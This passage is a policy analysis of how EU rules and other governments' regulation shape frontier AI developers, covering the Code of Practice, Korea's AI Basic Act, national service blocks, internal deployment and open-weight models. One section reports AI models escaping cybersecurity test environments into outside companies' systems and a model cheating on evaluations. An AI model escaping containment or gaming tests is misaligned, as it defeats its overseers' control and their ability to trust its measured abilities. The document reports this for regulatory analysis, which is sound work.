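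The coalition makes it cheaper to apply the rule everywhere, because fewer customers remain outside it. But it barely changes the cost of keeping a separate version, which depends mostly on how the developer makes the product. The developer therefore makes the same choice in both columns. The coalition would change the outcome only in a closer case, such as if a separate version cost €40 million and the cost of applying the rule everywhere fell from €60 million to €30 million.

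A middle power that recruits partners makes the developer much less likely to leave, but it may do nothing for people in countries that haven't joined. Companies will keep their products for different markets quite separate when they have to. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that many global companies already sell different products in China.

### Do the EU's rules act on the model or on the paperwork?

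Analysts disagree about which column of the table better describes the EU's rules. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026) that companies can easily comply with AI rules in one market without doing the same elsewhere. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of the essay, he sees this as a difference from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. Under the AI Act, a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere while giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. This costs little because the developer has already paid to build the model, which is the expensive part.

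Iradukunda reached the opposite conclusion about the Code of Practice in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (October 2025), an essay for the ILINA Program. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere. Leicht is much more sceptical of EU influence in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, but he too considers it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market, so a condition of sale can amount in practice to a rule about development.

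The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that safety requirements may eventually force developers to change these models, and that the EU could then influence practice elsewhere if it specified its requirements early enough. The EU hasn't done so quickly. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026), published in September, says that many of the issues most important to providers are still unclear, and a developer can't build a requirement into training before knowing what it is. Whether the Code already affects the model itself varies by duty.

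Security is the hardest duty to limit to one market. A thief who copies a frontier model's files from a data centre in Virginia has the same model that Europeans use, so the developer can't protect it for Europe alone. Removing dangerous material from training data is also hard to limit this way. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) includes filtering and cleaning this data among the measures that companies can take under the Code, but a developer that did so only for Europe would have to train a second model almost from scratch. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and it would leave the company maintaining two sets of technology.

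Filters around a finished model are far easier to vary by market. A developer can use a separate program to check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The developer usually knows roughly where its customers are, so it could make the program stricter for customers in Europe at little cost. Extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse certain requests is an intermediate case. It costs much less than training a new model, but the developer would then have two versions to test and update.

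Testing and publication have effects abroad even when the model doesn't change. A developer that evaluates a model for the AI Office also has the results when it decides what to release in America. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies that follow the Code must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports. People outside the EU can read these summaries too, though the developer can still share the full reports only with the AI Office.

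Iradukunda therefore seems right about several of the Code's measures, but the Code leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their safeguards. A company that wants to limit the effect on its other markets can use a filter only in Europe instead of changing how it trains the model, provided the filter reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

A developer that made that choice would have told the AI Office in writing that the model was too risky to sell without the filter, while selling it that way elsewhere. Lawyers for an American victim would want to use that document as evidence. For the gravest risks, a filter that works only in Europe might not protect Europeans, because someone could get help with a biological weapon from the American version and release the weapon in Paris. The AI Office could reasonably reject a Europe-only filter on that ground, which is probably the best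 reason to expect the Code's most important safeguards to spread.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) thinks that even paperwork can spread if the EU designs it well. He describes a compliance team choosing between a package of documents for Europe alone and one that other regulators can also use. He proposes a standard summary of each evaluation, showing which version of the model the company tested, how much access the testers had, and which methods and hazards they covered. An official in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without ordering new tests. A standard summary would reduce the €60 million cost, shown in the table, of applying a reporting rule everywhere. Christoph expects less interest from countries that want their own AI industries, because they may prefer national tests that build local expertise.

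### Have companies held products back from Europe?

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU, but the best-known cases concern privacy and competition law. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, because the Irish data protection regulator wanted more information. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open their systems to competitors. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025.

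Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, rather than with the AI Act. When Meta released the models, their licence gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could still use the text-only versions. Adding the licence clause took Meta very little effort and didn't change the model people outside Europe received.

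These cases show that companies will give up part of the European market for a while, at least for a single product or feature. They are weak evidence about the rules for frontier models, because all three disputes began before those rules applied. Google and Meta both warned in 2025 that the Code would slow AI deployment in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), but Google still signed it.

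A later launch in Europe would suggest that the rules require substantial work, since a company that only had to fill in a form would have little reason to wait. But it wouldn't be a Brussels effect, because customers elsewhere would get the model before it had met the European requirements. The rule would have spread only if the developer postponed the launch everywhere until the tests were done.

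### Would developers have changed anyway?

Some of the Code's requirements were new to the industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". AI Frontiers noted that several companies had published no safety framework and that many reports on new models left out safety evaluations entirely. But the European parliamentarian Brando Benifei said at a 2026 summit in India that many companies already complied on risk mitigation, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance*. The Code probably required much bigger changes from companies without a framework than from the leading developers.

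Leading developers have made changes that match the Code, but it's harder to show that the Code caused them. In September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. Manipulation is one of the Code's four risks, and Google had just signed the Code, but it presented the change as a product of its own research. OpenAI would be a clearer test, because in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. If OpenAI now assesses its models for manipulation to comply with the Code, the EU has brought back a kind of testing that the company had chosen to drop from its framework.

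American state laws make it harder still to identify the EU's influence. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Code allows more time than that for most kinds of harm, so a developer with a single procedure for reporting incidents covered by both would usually have to meet New York's deadline.

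The EU still requires more in several respects. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold for a frontier model. The Code normally requires outside evaluators, whereas California only requires developers to disclose how much they used them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that California's central concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a small fraction of what the EU could fine a large developer.

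Leicht doubts that the transparency the EU secured adds much to what SB 53 provides. He is probably right about published frameworks, which large developers would now have to produce for California anyway. His point applies less to outside testing and the AI Office's power to examine a model itself, since California requires neither.

It's also possible that the EU influenced California. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added the duty to publish a framework that July, the same month the Commission published the Code. But he had already proposed stricter duties in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and both he and the Code's drafters could draw on companies' existing frameworks. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that he was following the EU.

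Better evidence would be a change that neither American law nor a developer's earlier plans could explain. For example, if a developer began to commission outside tests for models between the two compute thresholds, having never done so before, the EU's rules would be the most likely reason. Internal records would settle more cases. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their practices after this year's incidents, but even a full answer might not separate the effect of the law from that of the companies' own alarm.

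It is easier to find out whether a safeguard has reached other markets. Researchers can send the same dangerous requests from European and American accounts and compare the replies. If only the European accounts received stricter refusals, Christoph would be right about that safeguard. If the refusals were identical, the developer would be using one standard for both markets, though it might have chosen that standard for its own reasons. If the Code were later relaxed, the developer's response would help show whether it had added the safeguard only to satisfy the EU, because it could then remove it.

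## What have countries outside the EU tried?

Most middle powers have published something about general-purpose AI, but outside the EU very little of it requires developers to do anything. Several governments have got quicker results by blocking a chatbot or threatening to, often under laws that were not about AI.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues made the most complete count, reading the official texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, in June and July 2026. They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and checking claims about them, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They split 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills into 382 provisions and recorded whom each one addresses and the consequences of ignoring it. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing,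 and outside experts checked the results for each country.

This method measures what texts require, so it rates a law that nobody enforces as stronger than a guideline that every company obeys. It leaves out defence and companies' own promises. The four areas come partly from the EU's AI Act, and Schwab and colleagues concede that this helps the EU score well.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have rules or proposals in at least three of the four areas. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, possibly because the main table lists evaluation provisions for Taiwan while the text says it has none.) Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while half the jurisdictions have none of their own.

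The gap is clearest in evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six of them binding. They write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, yet they list a South Korean article in their findings as imposing one. That article requires developers of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care and lending, only to make an effort to get their systems certified beforehand. So the abstract is right in substance, and only the EU compels developers to test.

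The non-binding provisions are also vague about what counts as a good result. Most name a type of test but no benchmark or pass mark, and 90 of the 136 allow a company or agency to assess itself. Only two documents in the whole sample, the EU's Code of Practice and a British paper on evaluation methods, call for measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the main question in assessing biological weapons risk.

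The other areas have similar gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI and 24 concern what a system can do. A regulator could test for a forbidden capability before release, but it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. No binding rule in force outside the EU requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

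Much of this follows from who writes the rules. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the survey existed before anyone gave them responsibility for AI, and they regulate the firms they already knew. Their existing powers can give even voluntary guidance some force. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that is formally voluntary, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The disadvantage is that rules adapted from other areas still apply only to the events they originally covered, so if a model fails without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, a financial supervisor may never hear about it.

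### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only individual country in the survey that has chosen to impose binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (이수경, 2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the law applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company with no server or office in the country can therefore still have duties under it. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the Act covers high-impact AI, safety duties for "high-performance" AI, and transparency about AI-generated content.

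In South Korea's AI law, only the safety duties for high-performance AI are aimed at frontier models. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), developers must manage risks over the system's whole life, protect users, and report to the science ministry on what they have done. The duties apply only to models that reach 10^26 operations of training compute, the same threshold as California's. Schwab and colleagues write that a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk from training compute alone. Korean officials said in January that no model then in service met their criteria. The latest American models have probably passed the compute threshold since, but that alone doesn't make them subject to these duties.

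The duty with the widest effect so far is a humbler one. A foreign AI company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day
- a previous fine for disobeying an order from the ministry.

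The representative submits the developer's safety results to the ministry, can ask the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and checks that the developer's documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the breach as the developer's own.

South Korea's penalties are very small. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, about $20,000. The lowest ceiling in the EU's rules for general-purpose models is several hundred times higher. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, even for repeat offences. If a developer breaches its safety duties, the ministry must first order it to comply and can fine it only for ignoring that order.

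For now, the ministry is mostly not collecting even these sums. Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) that it had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly, which has led to a grace period of at least a year. The US International Trade Administration tells American exporters that Korean officials will generally defer investigations and fines during 2026, except after serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

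So 2026 has tested what developers do when a law applies to them but ignoring it has almost no consequences. More than six months after the duty began, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and registered it, Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*. Google had applied and was still completing its paperwork, and OpenAI hadn't finished registering. The ministry said it would call the main foreign companies to a meeting before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them and urge them to register.

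People in the industry gave Lee Na-yeon two explanations. The companies had been talking to the ministry since before the law took effect and saw no urgency in completing a formality. Some may also have been waiting to see whether parliament would pass a bill from May that would require them to appoint their Korean subsidiaries instead of an outside agent. That requirement would make a practical difference. When the privacy regulator checked compliance with a similar duty under the privacy law, it found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named law firms or other entities even though they had Korean subsidiaries.

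Another Korean agency, the competition and consumer regulator, has since taken a harder line. In November, it told large overseas platforms, including OpenAI and Google, to appoint representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that platforms that fail to do so may face an immediate investigation. If OpenAI meets this deadline after missing the earlier one, the threat of enforcement will be the most likely reason.

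The AI Basic Act is still unsettled. On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee decided to amend it and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to Kim (김, 2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. Ten days later, Kim reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) on complaints that the Act leaves unclear who has which duties, and who is liable when an AI agent acting on its own causes an accident. The Act also has no channel for reporting serious AI incidents, although the ministry was consulting in the summer on rules that might add one. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model to comply with the Act. Seoul also faces American trade pressure and may well extend the grace period.

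### Japan, Brazil and Britain

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no penalties. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate misuse and give advice. Schwab and colleagues record no binding Japanese provision in any of their four areas, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The government also has some leverage as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, with another check after a major model update. This applies only to companies that want government contracts, and neither the guideline nor the law lets officials stop the sale of a model they find dangerous.

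Brazil has been more ambitious but slower. In December 2024 its Senate passed a general AI bill that would require providers to assess risks and report serious incidents. The bill was still in a lower-house committee in July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues finished counting binding provisions. It leaves regulators to set the deadline for incident reports, and they haven't done so. Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from criminal, electoral and court rules instead. One requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, but none applies to developers of general-purpose models. Similar bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would bind developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

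Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the country still has no such law. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, has since pressed ministers to decide. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework. The government has no legal power to make developers give it access to a model, provide evidence of the model's safety before release or report an incident, and it cannot stop a deployment. The committee points out that nobody can make a company act when the AI Security Institute disagrees with the company's safety assessment. It also wants controls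 on how developers train models and use them internally, which no middle power outside the EU has seriously attempted.

Ministers have answered that international agreement should come first. They hope to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree common standards (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and argued against having a domestic law at all. He said that controlling the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, and worried that Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Officials similarly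 fear that a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American models.

Reynolds describes a real risk but probably overstates it. Britain has about a seventh of the EU's population, so a developer would give up much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. But the main frontier developers have stayed in the EU, where the law already requires them to evaluate their most capable models, and a British law that accepted the same evidence would add little to their costs. The objection about the institute is stronger, because companies give it early access voluntarily and can withdraw that access without leaving the market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

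### When governments block a service

While most of these bills were pending, regulators in several countries acted against particular products. Most used existing powers over personal data or online content. The table sets out the main cases, including one in which a Brazilian regulator stopped a company from using people's data for training but didn't block a service.

| Case | Demand | What the company did | Where the change applied | Time |
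|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Explain data use, let people object, check ages | Met enough of the conditions to return | Mostly Italy or Europe | 4 weeks |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Stop training AI on Brazilians' posts | Told users and made objecting easier | Brazil | 8 weeks |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Explain data use | Denied that EU law applied to it | Nowhere | Blocked within 2 days |
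| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Obey Korean privacy law | Changed its privacy policy and data transfers | Partly Korea only | 10 weeks |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Stop sexualised images of real people | Restricted image editing | Partly worldwide | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Canada and OpenAI, 2026 | Tell police about dangerous users | Lowered its bar for reporting | Partly Canada only | Under a week |

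Italy's data protection authority was the first to act. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. Two weeks later the authority published a list of conditions, most due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form that Europeans could use to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check for Italian users. That same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. This was the only change that applied worldwide, and Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told Reuters that it didn't result from the Italian ban.

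One Italian condition did concern the model itself. The authority wanted people to be able to correct false statements ChatGPT made about them. OpenAI replied that this was technically impossible and offered to delete the data instead. The authority let the service return on that basis.

The same authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block two days after sending its first questions. Italy's competition authority had more success by asking for less. It opened a case in June 2025 over DeepSeek's failure to warn users that its chatbot can generate false information, and closed it in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

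DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's privacy regulator. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected Korean law, and in mid-February 2025 suspended new downloads of its app on the regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a Chinese company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, published a privacy policy for Korea and let users keep their prompts out of training. Downloads resumed at the end of April.

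The Grok case involved many more governments. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Malaysia's regulator complained that X relied mainly on victims to report abuse. The Philippines followed within a week. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers, and that X would block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, Malaysia on the 23rd and Indonesia on 1 February.

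Indonesia and Malaysia probably hastened this change, but authorities elsewhere were also acting. Britain's online safety regulator had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on the day X changed its rules. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the change found that it still produced sexualised images in many cases, sometimes after they had told it that the person in the picture hadn't consented.

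The EU turned the demand into law with an amendment to the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and bans "nudification" apps and AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban covers both tools made for these purposes and systems that a company sells without reasonable safeguards against such use, so it can apply to a general-purpose image generator like Grok's. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Developers can comply without retraining a model, and most will presumably just add a filter.

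Canada's dispute with OpenAI began with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over violent content, but judged that there was no imminent threat and didn't tell the police. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed this, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa and refused to rule out legislation. Within two days of the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also said it would have reported the account under its current criteria, but it had already loosened those in the preceding months, so the minister's pressure doesn't explain all the change. The new criteria appear to be general company policy, while the police contact is for Canada.

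Canada had no law requiring any of this. Schwab and colleagues found no Canadian duty to report serious AI incidents, and an expert told them that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the main frontier developers haven't signed it. A minister who could point to a specific case and public outrage got more from OpenAI in a week than the code had in more than two years.

### Which demands worked?

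Companies gave way when a government asked for a specific change that their staff could make in a few weeks, such as a privacy notice, an opt-out form, a filter or a rule about when to call the police. Italy gave OpenAI a list of changes and a deadline. Canada's demand was broader, but it was clear which account the company should have reported.

The outcome also depended on whether the company accepted the regulator's authority. Within a few weeks, Italy and South Korea asked DeepSeek similar questions about the same app. DeepSeek rejected Italy's authority and lost access to the market, then cooperated with South Korea and was back in ten weeks. It may have responded differently because the Korean regulator negotiated a pause that let existing users keep the app, while the Italian regulator issued an order as soon as it received an unsatisfactory answer. The threat of a block is stronger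 against a company that wants to stay in a market than against one that denies ever operating there.

Older laws were more useful than new ones. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to change how it handled data in ten weeks, while the ministry in charge of the AI Basic Act couldn't get OpenAI to complete a registration in six months. The privacy regulator could investigate at once, which the ministry had promised not to do.

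Companies extended changes beyond the country that asked for them mainly when other countries were asking too, or when keeping the old practice elsewhere would have looked indefensible. X, for example, would have struggled to justify stopping Grok from digitally undressing Malaysians while letting it continue with Australians. Even so, X kept part of its fix local, and OpenAI offered its objection form only in Europe. Both measures were easy to limit to one region.

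None of the demands made a company retrain a model. Brazil came closest in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts, under threat of a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). But the order concerned data for future training, and the regulator lifted it at the end of August once Meta agreed to notify users and let them object more easily. The opt-outs that OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced likewise removed some people's data from later training but left existing models unchanged. Italy's request for corrections would have required changes to an existing model, but the authority dropped it when OpenAI said it couldn't comply. A regulator can't easily check such a claim. Retraining also takes months and a lot of money, so a developer might prefer to lose a medium-sized market for a while.

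The successful demands also concerned harm that anyone could see. Victims posted the images that Grok had made of them, and journalists found out about the banned account in Canada. A government can't point to similar evidence that an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. The government would have to find those dangers before it could make an equally specific demand about them.

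## Which models do market rules fail to reach?

Market rules work best when a developer wants to offer a model in a country and could withdraw it if the government objected. They have the least effect on the newest models while developers use them only internally, because a foreign government has no sales to restrict, and on models that anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't retrieve the copies.

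### Why do unreleased models matter?

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

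The use that causes the most concern is AI research. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has helped make their training more efficient, and Anthropic uses Claude models to help develop their successors. If models took over most of this work, capabilities could rise faster than a developer's staff could check them, and a flaw in one model might pass into the next. A rule that took effect only when the developer began selling the model would come too late to prevent either problem.

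### What does EU law require before release?

California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. The EU's AI Act has no such clause, so lawyers have to infer whether it covers this use from provisions written mainly with products in mind.

Both sides can quote recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. In the version on the website *AI Act Documents*, providers' obligations apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The recital excludes models used before that point only for research, development and prototyping. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service.

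Pistillo finds this last argument for covering internal deployment the most persuasive. A trained model can't do research for a company until engineers connect it to tools, code and computing power, and by then it is part of an AI system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for "own use in the Union". On this reading, the model is legally on the market as soon as the developer's European staff start using the system, even if no customer has seen it. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to less capable specialised systems used inside a company but not to its most powerful models.

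The words "in the Union" make the argument easier to get around. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, and an engineer there who used an unreleased coding agent would probably bring it within the Act. The company could avoid this by keeping unreleased models away from its European staff. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if those staff used research results the model produced in America, since the Act covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. A court might well hesitate to accept this reading, because the Act would then cover almost any American developer with a European office.

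Developers could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that a model that invents better training methods is used for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research means experiments in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps the company use its chips more efficiently would not.

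He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. CERN's particle collider is large and plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. The purpose of AI research can also change quickly, because a general discovery about how models learn may shape the developer's next product.

The Code of Practice deals with the period before release more directly. Signatories commit to reducing risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to deciding whether the risks are acceptable before they continue developing or using a model (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition). The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a company must describe in its model report how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

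But the company can wait to finish that report until just before it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may not learn about months of internal use until they are over. The Code also can't widen the Act's scope, so if the Act doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company, a signatory that breaks its promise about that model has broken no law.

### Do the rules cover a model under test?

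Disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer of 2026 provide a test case for market rules. Each said that models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for its test and that the test environment failed to contain the models, while Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. According to Soares, Google said that its model had entered three companies' systems after treating them as part of the exercise.

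The European Commission says the Act's duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.) This position follows the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat everything the provider later develops from one pre-training run as the same model. A version that engineers are still testing may therefore legally be the same model that customers already use.

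That matters because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act only before a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. A developer testing an update to a model that it already sells in Europe could hardly rely on this exclusion. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that Anthropic gave European bodies access to Mythos 5 in June and that the same model behaved alarmingly in cyber tests that came to light in July. If any of those tests took place after the model was first supplied in Europe, they would probably fall outside the exclusion.

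The Commission has a weaker case if the model came from a new pre-training run and nobody outside the company had used it. It can point out that the Act has some force before release, because providers must notify it of a systemic-risk model even before training ends. A developer's lawyers would reply that lawmakers wrote that duty explicitly and could have done the same for other duties. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts haven't agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that is still being tested.

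The exclusion in Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission. A model that had entered a real company's computers was certainly operating in such conditions. But the Act defines this testing as something a company does outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and none of the three developers seems to have planned that. A court would have to decide whether the developers' plan or the outcome counts.

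The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. In October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the AI Office had asked whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

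Developers probably use many of the same procedures to contain models they sell and models they don't. The Commission could therefore reasonably treat a model's escape as evidence that a company manages the risks of its existing products badly, without proving that the escaped model was on the market. It would still need to show that the weakness that allowed the escape affected a model covered by the Act.

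Even if the Commission wins that argument, it may struggle to find a useful remedy. Ordering a model off the European market has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He wants regulators to spell out which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer a binding commitment to take such precautions in order to end an investigation. That would protect outsiders sooner than a long court case, but it would leave the legal question open for the next developer.

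Victims might sue instead, but Gori sees a difficulty with that too. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that defence should be enough for AI, or whether courts should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. In OpenAI's case, METR had warned in June that one of the models involved had cheated so often in tests that METR couldn't reliably measure its abilities.

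### Why can't a government recall an open-weight model?

A developer that runs its model as a service can add a filter, suspend a customer or switch the model off for a whole country. It can do none of this to a copy that someone makes by downloading the model's trained parameters and runs on another computer. The copy works without any contact with the developer, and its owner can change it or pass it on.

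For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a system back or disabling its use. A developer of an open-weight model can obey an order to withdraw it by deleting the file from its own pages and asking others to do the same. Withdrawal may still be worthwhile, because many businesses won't use a model that has lost its official source and its updates. A recall would require finding every copy, and the people most likely to misuse the model probably wouldn't delete theirs.

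Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model from theft only until it publishes the parameters, according to Zacherl's edition. The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model available for download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But whenever a developer anywhere publishes a stronger open-weight model, signatories may stop protecting a few more of their own.

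### How does the AI Act treat open models?

Open models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, and a provider outside the EU doesn't need an authorised representative for them. The duties on copyright and training data still apply.

To qualify, a downloadable model must also have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without payment (European Commission, 2025). Research-only licences fail this test, as do licences that impose extra terms on companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

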